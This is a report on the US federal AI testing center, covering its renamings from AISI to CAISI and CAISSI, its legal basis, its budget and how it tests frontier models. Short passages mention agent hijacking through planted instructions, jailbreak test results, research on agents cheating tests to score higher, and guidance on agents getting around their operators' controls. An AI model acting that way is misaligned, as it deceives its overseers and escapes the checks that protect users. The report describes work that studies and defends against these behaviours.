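# US Federal Bodies for AI Testing and Coordination: The AI Safety Institute, Its Successors and Their Overlap with Other Agencies

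## The federal AI testing center from 2023 to 2026

The United States government has one small civilian office that tests the most capable AI models. The office is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute (AISI), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since the autumn of 2026. This report calls it "the Center" throughout.

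The Center's staff test frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Much of this work is pre-deployment evaluation. A developer gives the Center a model before its public release, and researchers measure, for example, how well it breaks into computer systems or how much it would help someone make a biological weapon. The Center shares its findings with the developer and other agencies, but it cannot forbid a release or order a change. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an analysis from July 2026, notes that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to it.

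The companies also test their own models, but a government tester can check them independently. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) compares this to car safety testing, in which federal researchers crash cars with dummies inside and publish the results, so buyers don't have to take the maker's word. Government scientists also know things that the companies don't, above all about weapons. In a briefing on 27 March, NIST (2026) described the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that the Center chairs and whose experts take part in the Center's tests for national security risks. Its members come from Homeland Security, Energy, the Pentagon, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. Chinese models also need testing, because Americans can often download and run them without any American company having vouched for them.

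Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, raised a fair objection, asking AP what role government testing really plays if the largest companies set up internal evaluation teams and hire outside firms as well. AP's reporter notes that the companies can limit those firms' access and drop them, but they could also stop working with the Center. The Center's advantage over a hired firm is that the developer doesn't pay it and that it can bring in colleagues with security clearances.

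A federal office can rest on four kinds of support, which differ mainly in who can withdraw them. A statute is a law that Congress passes. It can create an office, set its duties and compel private companies, and only another statute can undo it. Writing an office into a statute is called codifying it. An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. It binds agencies immediately, applies to private companies only where a statute already gives the president that power, and lasts until a president cancels it. An appropriation is money that Congress allows an agency to spend, usually for a single year; an authorization only permits a later appropriation. A voluntary agreement is a contract or memorandum between the agency and a company, and it lasts as long as both want it. Congress has never codified the Center's tasks. The office has depended on instructions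 from higher in the executive branch, about $10 million a year and the cooperation of the companies it tests, and this explains most of what has happened to it since 2023.

### From AISI to CAISI

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI, on 30 October 2023, and the Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute the same week. In the order, Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. Cooperation with the institute was voluntary. According to AP, leading companies agreed to share details of their models with it and to follow the administration's guidelines on tests and transparency reports. In 2024 NIST launched a consortium alongside the institute, with about 200 industry partners, according to The National's *US government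 AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, led it until February 2025.

Biden's second instruction, in an October 2024 national security memorandum, made the institute the government's main point of contact for companies on voluntary testing of their frontier models. It is unclear whether that memorandum still has any force. In June 2026 the White House published a newer national security memo, whose section on AI threats mentions security officials but not the Center, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times.

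The Republican platform of 2024 had promised to repeal Biden's order, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026) recounts that he saw the Biden-era rules as a threat to American competitiveness against China. The revocation cancelled the order's instructions, including the reporting duty, but did not abolish the institute. The Commerce Department had set up the institute inside an agency with its own powers and budget, and chose to keep it.

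What the department would do with it took some months to emerge. The institute had no place at that winter's AI summit in Paris. In late May Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that a new name was coming, one that would have kept the word "safety", and that an early draft of the press release left the office with largely the same responsibilities. (Both claims came from unnamed sources.) The name that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick actually announced, on 3 June 2025, had no "safety" in it. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that national security had long served as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The statement gave the Center six tasks:

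- develop guidelines and best practices for the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may pose risks to national security;
- assess the capabilities of American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign ones, and the state of international competition;
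- look for security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors;
- coordinate with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies on methods and tests;
- represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of its technology, and work for American dominance of international AI standards.

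The Center's purpose covers a narrower range of concerns than the Biden-era one. "Trustworthy" AI could include bias, misinformation or the effects on workers, while the 2025 text confines the Center's evaluations to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Rivalry with China became central, with two of the six tasks concerning foreign systems. The institute had engaged with other governments on AI safety, but the Center was also tasked with resisting their rules.

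The testing changed much less. The first role in Lutnick's statement, "primary point of contact" for industry, is one that Biden's memorandum had already assigned. The Center stayed in NIST and continued to test by voluntary agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, kept relationships with it that began under Biden. Research on hijacking also continued after the name change. Hijacking means slipping malicious instructions to an AI agent (a model that acts on its own through software tools) so that it works for the attacker. Staff published their first experiments on it in January 2025, and NIST's 2026 briefing presents an automated attack system built to pursue the same question.

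Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the announcement as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in a statement MacKenzie published for the group, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carson had an interest in reading it that way because his group wanted the office to survive. But at an awards ceremony a week earlier, Lutnick had also described a role much like what AISI had been doing. *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an ETCentric article citing the trade outlet Deadline, reports him saying that people want a place to ask whether someone has checked a model and whether it is safe, and adding that "we're not going to regulate it".

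### The tasks in the AI Action Plan

Seven weeks after the renaming, on 23 July 2025, the White House released America's AI Action Plan, a list of more than 90 recommended actions for federal agencies. NIST counts itself by name in over 25 of them. Many of those belong to other parts of NIST, such as its Information Technology Laboratory, which handles deepfake forensics and the revision of NIST's general framework for AI risk. NIST staff have linked at least six to the Center in their own presentations:

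- **Measurement science.** The Center is to support the science of measuring and evaluating AI models. Its attack system belongs here, and so does its research on how AI agents cheat in tests to score higher.
- **National security evaluations.** The Center is to build these and keep them up to date, which it does with the TRAINS Taskforce.
- **Chinese models.** It is to study frontier models from China and, "as appropriate", publish evaluations of how closely they follow Communist Party talking points and censorship.
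- **Guidelines for other agencies.** These should let federal agencies evaluate AI systems themselves. A draft on automated evaluations was open for public comment until the end of March 2026.
- **Data centers.** The Center shares the work on technical standards for high-security AI data centers with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the National Security Council.
- **Incident response.** Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, slides for a workshop in May, quote the plan's call for NIST, "including CAISI", to work with industry on getting AI into the standards and frameworks for responding to incidents.

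The plan is not law, came with no money and obliges no company to do anything. But it gave the Center a presidential document to cite, which the office had lacked since January 2025, and the Center quickly produced results under it. Later in 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. When tested with a common jailbreaking technique, the same model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. In the same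 release, Lutnick said the report was clear "that American AI dominates". The measurements may well be sound, but they were published with a political message, long before anyone reported that White House officials were intervening in the Center's work.

NIST kept "safety" in the consortium's name until late May 2026, when it renamed the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, citing a recommendation of the plan. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the consortium had grown to about 280 members and that NIST had not shared records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. The consortium, too, kept some of its old subjects, as one of its six new task groups deals with chemical and biological security and another with risks and impacts.

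### 2026: three heads in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department put Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in charge of the Center, and he held the job for four days. AP reports only that the Center hired and fired a director within days. The Wall Street Journal and Transformer both attribute the removal to the White House, which, according to the Journal, abruptly asked him to resign. The reason is less certain. The administration was feuding with Anthropic at the time, and the Journal writes that some officials, whom it does not name, felt the removal stemmed from the feud. Transformer also attributes the removal "in part" to antipathy toward the company.

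Chris Fall took over the same month. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and then been a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government. When he got the job, he was advising the deputy secretary of commerce. The administration's attitude to testing was changing when he arrived. Anthropic had withheld its model Mythos from the public because it was so good at finding security holes in software. According to Expansión, Mythos appears to have prompted the White House, which had opposed intervention, to start examining models before release.

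For a few weeks this seemed to favor the Center. On 5 May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The department soon removed the announcement from its website without explanation, but the text survives on a press release service as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on AI. There is no report that the agreements lapsed.

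Trump signed that order, Executive Order 14409, in June. It sets up a classified review for the models most capable in cyber operations. A week later, the Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the Center to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the order into effect. The Center continued testing internally. The account of the instruction comes entirely from unnamed sources. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, praised Cairncross on the record and referred to a whole-of-government effort, but did not mention the halt in her quoted remarks. The same unnamed sources described a quarrel inside the administration, with some officials upset at Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work that the Center was already doing.

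AP's statement in November that the Center "has stopped publishing its research" is too strong. On 17 July, about a month after the reported halt, the Center released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The Center judged this Chinese model to be probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) at its release in June, with overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test with the British government's AI Security Institute, followed on 23 July. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The two institutes updated that assessment on 12 August.

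Both of these concern Chinese models. The halt may have covered only American ones, or it may have lapsed by July, since the Journal described it as lasting only while agencies implemented the order. The available reports don't show which. Published assessments do seem to stop after Kimi K3. In mid-November, a news list on NIST's website showed no later ones, though the list may be incomplete.

The Center also issues guidance. On 16 October, it joined the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency for cyber defense, in publishing *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). Its ten voluntary practices cover cases in which an AI agent gets around its operator's controls by taking significant actions that nobody instructed. One is to notify the government. According to ExecutiveGov's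 *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, NIST presented the document as progress on the Action Plan's incident-response task. AP's statement therefore holds only for the Center's assessments of particular models since August.

Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, made a narrower complaint. In a letter to Lutnick on 13 August, Khanna (2026) wrote that the Center had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, even though the Action Plan explicitly called for them. The published summaries support this claim. The 2025 DeepSeek release included a finding on party narratives, but the key findings on GLM-5.2 cover capability, safeguards and security, and the Kimi K3 test covers only cyber operations. However, the plan's words "as appropriate" allow the department to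 withhold such results. Khanna asked for answers by 1 September.

By then Fall had resigned, leaving in July after three months. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reports that a department spokesperson confirmed the resignation on 20 July. *Who is Arvind Raman?*, in the Financial Express, notes that the department gave no reason. An unnamed department official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was interim. Khanna's letter describes Fall as a second man ousted by the White House, but the evidence for that is much weaker than in Burns's case. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting head while keeping his NIST post. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but AP found that there was still none on 8 November.

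### A third name and a line to the White House

The center got its third name, CAISSI, between mid-August, when official texts still used CAISI, and 12 October, when the press was using the new name. The change came from an executive order that required agencies to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and in documents other than statutes. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) carried the new term by 30 September.

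This renaming changed less than the first. The mission statement on the Center's current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the six tasks from 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other notable edit replaces the Information Technology Laboratory with "NIST staff" as the Center's partner in standards work.

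Reports about who directs the Center's work suggest otherwise. On 12 October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior Center officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* attributes the plan to an unnamed White House official, who said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the Center's leaders closer to White House decisions. An unnamed senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the Center six months earlier. That would put the invitation in April, the month of Burns's removal and two months before publication stopped. If that is right, the two men were involved in the Center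 before the June order.

AP reported a looser arrangement on 8 November. Two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff, said that officials of the Center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which AP does not name. The two accounts are consistent and come from different kinds of source (current officials in one, former officials in the other), so it seems likely that the White House does direct some of the Center's work. It is not established whether the three officials ever moved. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the Center and pointed instead to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force he had announced in October.

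Critics told AP that the arrangement could politicize judgments about cyberattacks and bioweapons, and that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, sees a wider shift in which the administration treats model safety as a national security matter, to be handled in secret and at the executive branch's discretion. He thinks this comes at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Others expect that being closer to the president will bring the Center more prominence and perhaps more money.

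The second view is stronger than it may seem. The Center has never been legally independent, although AP calls it an "independent division" of the Commerce Department. The administration could remove its head, as it did with Burns, and its findings carried little weight. The Center seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the Commerce Department restricted exports of the company's models that June, but Transformer reports that the results had little influence on what followed. The Center may therefore gain influence by working for people who make decisions. But it stands to lose the freedom it had as a civilian agency to show its results to the public and to other researchers. It was reportedly ordered to stop publishing in June, so part of that loss came before any move to the White House.

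On 24 November the Center's page named no director.

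## The Center's legal authority and budget

No statute names the Center or gives it any power of its own. It works under laws that Congress wrote for NIST as a whole, and NIST's leadership and the Commerce Department decide which office does the work. This is why the department could create the Center and rename it twice without asking Congress.

### What the law allows

NIST's general statute dates from 1901, and its main list of functions is now in section 272(b) of title 15 of the United States Code. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a July budget hearing, summarizes the core of the list. NIST keeps the national standards of measurement, provides methods for measuring against them, and makes sure the standards are compatible with those of other countries. The subsection also authorizes NIST to develop ways of testing equipment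 and "systems", advise government and industry on technical problems, sign research contracts, and work with companies and other agencies on voluntary standards. These functions are not specific to AI, but a language model is a system, so measuring how well it breaks into computers fits comfortably within the text.

Congress dealt with AI directly in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, part of that year's defense authorization act. Section 5301 added a section to NIST's statute (15 U.S.C. 278h-1). The new section requires NIST to support technical standards for trustworthy AI and for detecting bias, and to maintain a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. It also allows NIST to support research on the safety and robustness of AI systems, including their resistance to attack, and on benchmarks and auditing methods.

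Most of the Center's tests fall under the optional part of this law, so an administration could stop testing frontier models without breaking it. It would find it harder to drop the work on bias. Lutnick's 2025 statement left bias out of the Center's tasks, but the duty belongs to NIST, and only Congress can remove it.

NIST can work jointly with a company under section 12 of the Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act of 1980 (15 U.S.C. 3710a). Congress added the section in 1986 so that federal laboratories could do research with private firms under a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. Both the laboratory and the company may contribute staff, equipment and services, but only the company may contribute money. The Center mostly needs developers to provide access to unreleased models.

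The same section forbids the laboratory to disclose trade secrets and confidential business information from its partner. The laboratory can also keep certain results of the joint work confidential for up to five years. A developer would be unlikely to share an unreleased model without such protection. But the Center can therefore reveal less about an American model it tests under a CRADA than about a Chinese model it downloads. This may be one reason so many of its published assessments concern Chinese models.

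### What no law gives it

The Center cannot require a developer to hand over a model or documents about it. It also cannot delay a release, fine a company or order another agency to act on its findings. Congress has given NIST compulsory powers in other fields. For example, the National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002 lets NIST investigators enter the site of a building collapse and subpoena evidence. They have no equivalent power over an AI developer, even after a serious accident. The Associated Press's comparison with car safety does not extend to these powers, because the agency that crash-tests cars also sets national safety standards and can order a recall.

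NIST comes closest to binding anyone through the Federal Information Processing Standards. It drafts them, and the secretary of commerce can make them compulsory for federal agencies' own computer systems, except national security systems (40 U.S.C. 11331). In the report on its fiscal 2027 spending bill, the House Appropriations Committee (2026) urged NIST to issue AI-related standards consistent with this authority. Such a standard could perhaps require an agency to test a model before using it, which would matter to developers who sell to the government, though developers without federal customers could ignore it.

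The committee's paragraph on the Center refers only to "voluntary standards, testing, and evaluation". A few pages later, on the screening of synthetic DNA orders, the committee asked the Commerce Department to identify gaps in its legal authority and recommend enforcement mechanisms, a request it did not make in the paragraph on the Center.

A developer that declines a test therefore breaks no law and does not have to explain why. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would have faced no penalty for refusing their May agreements. The Center's options after a refusal depend on how the model is released. If anyone can download it, staff can test it anyway. If the developer sells access online, staff can in principle buy it, but by then the public can use the model too, and staff can test it only with the developer's safeguards switched on. If the model is unreleased and on the developer's own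 servers, staff cannot test it without the developer's cooperation.

A developer can also accept a test and then ignore the result. The Center can then repeat its warning, publish its findings or take them to an agency with more power. Publication puts some pressure on a company that cares about its reputation, but the Center needs its superiors' permission to publish, and since June it has reportedly not had permission for at least some models. Going to another agency helps only if that agency has a suitable power and is willing to use it. The Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's models in June using its powers over exports, which the Center doesn't share.

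Companies have still cooperated, and some want a stronger Center. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the Center more money and support, according to the Associated Press.

The British experience suggests that a lack of compulsory powers isn't the Center's only problem. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute has no direct regulatory powers either, yet Transformer noted that the safety reports OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, each list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the Center, though the Center may have reported its own findings privately. The British institute does have much more money than the Center.

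### Appropriations from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2027

Each federal fiscal year starts on 1 October of the previous calendar year, so fiscal 2024 began a month before the Commerce Department announced the institute. Congress pays for the Center out of NIST's account for scientific and technical research. The Center's share usually appears in an explanatory statement or committee report accompanying the appropriations act, rather than in the act itself.

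| Fiscal year | Amount for the Center | State of the appropriation |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Up to $10 million | Enacted |
| 2025 | No separate amount | Full-year stopgap |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million | Enacted, January 2026 |
| 2027 | $27 million requested; up to $15 million in the House committee's report | Stopgap until 11 December 2026 |

For fiscal 2024, Congress provided "up to" $10 million, which set a ceiling but no minimum. Senate Democrats announced it as a "down payment". Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024) describes a letter in which four senators said they understood the $10 million would pay for more staff, faster work on testing environments and joint research partnerships. Representatives Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte asked for another $10 million and didn't get it. Congress also cut the overall budget of NIST, the parent agency, by nearly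 12% that year, according to FedScoop.

Congress passed no regular spending bill for the Commerce Department for fiscal 2025 and relied on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that extends earlier funding. Such a law generally sets funding for whole accounts, so the $10 million usually cited as the Center's 2025 funding is a reasonable estimate based on the year before, not an amount that Congress set.

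The explanatory statement for the fiscal 2026 appropriations act provides "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement science and "up to" $10 million for AI work through the Center, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. Trump signed the act on 23 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*, 2026).

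Much of NIST's $1.85 billion total that year was for one-time projects that members of Congress had chosen. According to the House Science Committee, these projects accounted for $405 million of the $1,249 million in NIST's research account. Without them, the account had $844 million, slightly less than the $857 million it had in 2025, when there were no such projects.

Congress also attached conditions that help the Center. According to Federal Budget IQ, agencies must follow the explanatory statement, give 45 days' notice of layoffs, and get the appropriations committees' approval before cutting a program listed in the statement. So the Commerce Department could not lawfully take away the Center's money on its own during the year. Congress has enacted nothing else that comes as close to protecting the Center, but these conditions are part of a spending law that Congress has to renew.

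In April 2026 the administration requested $27 million for the Center for fiscal 2027, while proposing to cut NIST as a whole by 54%, to $854 million. The proposal would have cut funding for quantum science and biotechnology and increased it for AI. According to the House Science Committee, about $11 million of the increase was for evaluating American and foreign systems. Another $5 million was for "research and publishing of evaluations of frontier models" and for promoting AI that protects free speech and American values. The reported halt to publication came two months after the request.

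The House Appropriations Committee set aside less, up to $15 million, and NIST would also have to use this money to fund a grant program on hardware security for AI chips and ways to verify their location. The grants would leave an increase of less than $5 million for model testing, and possibly close to nothing, since the committee's report doesn't specify their size. The committee approved the bill 32 to 28 on 13 May, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026).

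The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own Commerce bill on 12 November. By 24 November, the House had passed three of the year's twelve spending bills and the Senate had passed none, according to the law firm Akin's analysis *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). A continuing resolution kept government funding largely at the 2026 level until 11 December.

The White House budget office then asked Congress to extend it to 31 March, with exceptions for programs that couldn't manage at the old funding level. The exceptions named in Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) include NASA's Artemis program and submarines, but not the Center. If Congress agrees, the Center will probably operate at about the 2026 funding rate for half the fiscal year. The Democratic majorities that take over in January could then raise or lower the final amount.

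A House bill that would codify the Center would also authorize more funding for it, $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 through 2032, according to Roll Call (2026).

### Why the published figures differ

The $55 million figure for the Center comes from a misreading of the 2026 statement. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* (Cummings, 2026), an article on the website of a company that sells grant-writing software, credits the Center with the entire sum but then divides it into $10 million for the Center and $45 million for wider NIST research. A letter to House appropriators from Americans for Responsible Innovation and other signatories (2026) correctly describes the $55 million as NIST's AI funding, with $10 million of it for the Center.

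The administration's 2027 request supports the smaller number. Of the $27 million requested, $16.05 million is new money for the Center and $0.95 million is adjustments to the existing AI budget, which leaves exactly $10 million.

Transformer's estimate of about $15 million for 2026 includes $5 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. Congress created the fund in 2017 to help civilian agencies modernize their technology, according to MeriTalk. The loan is very probably the $10 million that the fund awarded the institute in July 2024, because the fund pays its awards in installments. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) lists the award's purposes as evaluation tools, tests of models and safeguards, guidance, and technical research.

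GSA, which houses the fund, called the money an investment, Stevens called it a one-time grant, and Transformer calls it a loan. Agencies normally agree to repay the fund, but since 2021 its board has sometimes accepted much less than the full amount. GSA's announcement gives no repayment terms. If the Center had to repay everything, it would owe the equivalent of a full year's appropriation.

The Center's regular budget is $10 million a year, but it could spend about $15 million in 2026 because it also has temporary funding.

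### The comparison with the United Kingdom

The Associated Press puts the Center's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, while Transformer puts the British budget at almost six times the Center's. The ratios differ because the AP leaves out the modernization money and Transformer includes it, so the Center's budget is $10 million in the first comparison and $15 million in the second. Both imply similar British budgets, about $80 million and a little under $90 million.

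At $1.33 to the pound, $80 to 90 million is about £60 to 68 million. Neither outlet cites a British budget document, and both may have started from the same number, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. But the gap is so large that an error of $10 million or $20 million would hardly change the comparison.

Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff as the Center. With almost six times the money, it can spend up to twice as much per employee, and the extra money can go to computing, outside research and better pay.

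### Hiring and computing on a yearly budget

Money in NIST's research account stays available until NIST spends it, whereas appropriations normally last a year. The Center therefore doesn't have to use up its budget each September, but its managers can't know how much will come next. This makes it hard to hire permanent employees, who cost money for many years. In the autumn of 2026, the Center's budget for the current year could plausibly have ended up anywhere from $10 million to $27 million.

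The 2027 request included 34 new positions for AI work at NIST. NIST is unlikely to get them under a stopgap continuing resolution, which usually doesn't let agencies start new activities. The request's $16.05 million of new money comes to about $470,000 for each new position, far more than a federal salary, so a good part of it was presumably for computing and outside contracts. The Center's regular budget has stayed at about $10 million since 2024, while salaries have risen and the tests have become more demanding. A test in which an AI agent works for hours takes much more computing than a list of exam questions.

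One-time money is a poor remedy for this. It can pay for software, a contract or a temporary post, but permanent staff hired with it need another source of salary when it runs out. When the modernization fund announced its award, Stevens told FedScoop that investing in AI safety "requires consistent and sufficient appropriations".

The shortage of computing probably affects tests of downloaded Chinese models more than tests done with American developers. A cooperating American developer can run its model on its own machines and give the Center access, so the Center avoids much of the cost. The Center has to run a downloaded Chinese model on hardware it owns, rents or borrows, and the largest of these models need a lot of it. The Center can do these tests without anyone's consent, and they are the ones the administration has been most willing to publish.

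Because the Center is small, departures also disrupt it more than they would the British institute. Transformer describes the Center's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington and names Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who once led OpenAI's research on aligning models. But the AP reports that people have left, and the White House plan that CNA reported would take three senior officials from the Center.

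Officials in the executive branch and Congress accept that the Center needs more resources. Kratsios has told lawmakers that it would benefit from them, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a page collecting the outlet's coverage. Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the bill to codify the Center, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year. That is ten times its regular appropriation and slightly more than the British institute appears to have.

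## How the Center tests AI models

Because cooperation is voluntary, a test of an unreleased model starts with a signed agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two in August 2024, when the office was still the AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called these memoranda of understanding the first of their kind between the government and the industry. They gave the institute access to new models before and after public release, according to the security news site SC Media. FedScoop reported that the institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

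### The agreement

A memorandum of understanding records what both sides intend to do, and normally neither can enforce it in court. According to NIST's March 2026 briefing, such agreements give the Center's staff privileged access to models before and after release. Staff share results confidentially so that the developer can improve its safeguards and the Center can improve its methods. Under the agreements, the company also waives its terms of service so that staff may jailbreak the model, or trick it into ignoring its safeguards. An ordinary customer could lose their account for trying this.

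NIST lists its CRADAs separately, and most are with organizations that supply tests and data. The confidentiality of results on American models therefore seems to come from the memoranda, not (or not only) from the CRADA statute. If so, the Center and a developer could agree to publish more without a change in the law.

The department later renegotiated the 2024 memoranda to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that both partnerships were ongoing under updated terms (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The Center did not publish those terms with its announcement, so outsiders can't tell what either side gained or gave up.

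The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. They cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and joint research, and NIST added that they allow testing in classified environments. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* mostly describes research on methods. Microsoft and NIST are to develop shared datasets and procedures for adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately look for misuse and unexpected behavior. Microsoft also says that the Center will help test its frontier models but names no model or date, so signing an agreement does not necessarily commit a company to submitting every model.

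The Commerce Department removed its announcement within a week, and the link then led first to an error message and later to the Center's site, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). NIST had also posted the release on its own website. Companies choose whether to sign agreements with the Center, whose superiors decide how much to tell the public about them.

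A developer can also stay out. Meta, for example, is missing from the announcements of 2024 and May 2026.

### Access to the model

The developer decides which version of a model the Center gets, and when. According to NIST, companies frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. A model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one, so staff can learn more about its abilities when the safeguards are off. With a version that has its safeguards, they can also measure how hard it is for an attacker to get around them.

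Mixing up the two measurements leads to mistakes. In the July test of Kimi K3, NIST and the British institute switched off the system-level safeguards that the American comparison models have in their public versions. The American models' higher scores therefore show greater ability, but they don't show that an ordinary user could get the same help from them.

If the developer provides a model a few days before launch, staff have no time for long tests, and the company has little time to fix any problems they find. The developer may also keep training the model after the Center has tested it, in which case the public gets a slightly different system from the one the Center tested.

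Even a Chinese model can be hard to access. Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July and planned to make the parameters downloadable by 27 July. The two institutes published their assessment on 23 July and said that the way the model was hosted had limited them to a selection of their cyber tests.

Classified environments solve a different problem. Some of the knowledge needed to judge an answer about, say, nuclear weapons is itself secret, so staff cannot put the questions to a model on a company's ordinary servers. (The NSA's classified cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409 belongs to a separate review.)

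### The choice of risks and the TRAINS Taskforce

The Center tests AI models for the cyber, biological and chemical risks in Lutnick's 2025 instructions. It also measures general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, and tests how easily attackers can hijack AI agents. Its staff choose the tests, but they depend heavily on other agencies for tests of weapons risks.

The institute set up the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) in November 2024 with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* also lists the participating units, including the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office from the Pentagon, CISA from Homeland Security, and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories. The Pacific Northwest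 National Laboratory was one of the ten (PNNL, 2024).

By May 2026, NIST counted participants from more than 10 agencies, but it did not name the ones that had joined. The original remit went beyond the three risks in Lutnick's statement to include radiological and nuclear security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

Members lend the taskforce their experts and equipment, help write new tests, and take part in red-teaming, in which experts play the attacker. A biologist from the National Institutes of Health can tell whether a model's answer would help someone in a laboratory, which a computer scientist at the Center might not be able to judge. The taskforce also passes findings to the national security agencies that could use them. The Center can't order another department to send people, so a test can stall if the right expert is busy.

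The Center also gets tests from outside the government. Its partners include METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, the research institute RAND, the biosecurity group SecureBio and Carnegie Mellon University. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark (a standardized test for models) from its partnership with the Center. DualChem has 600 chemistry questions whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best model scored about 67%. The models usually answered even the questions they recognized as potentially dangerous.

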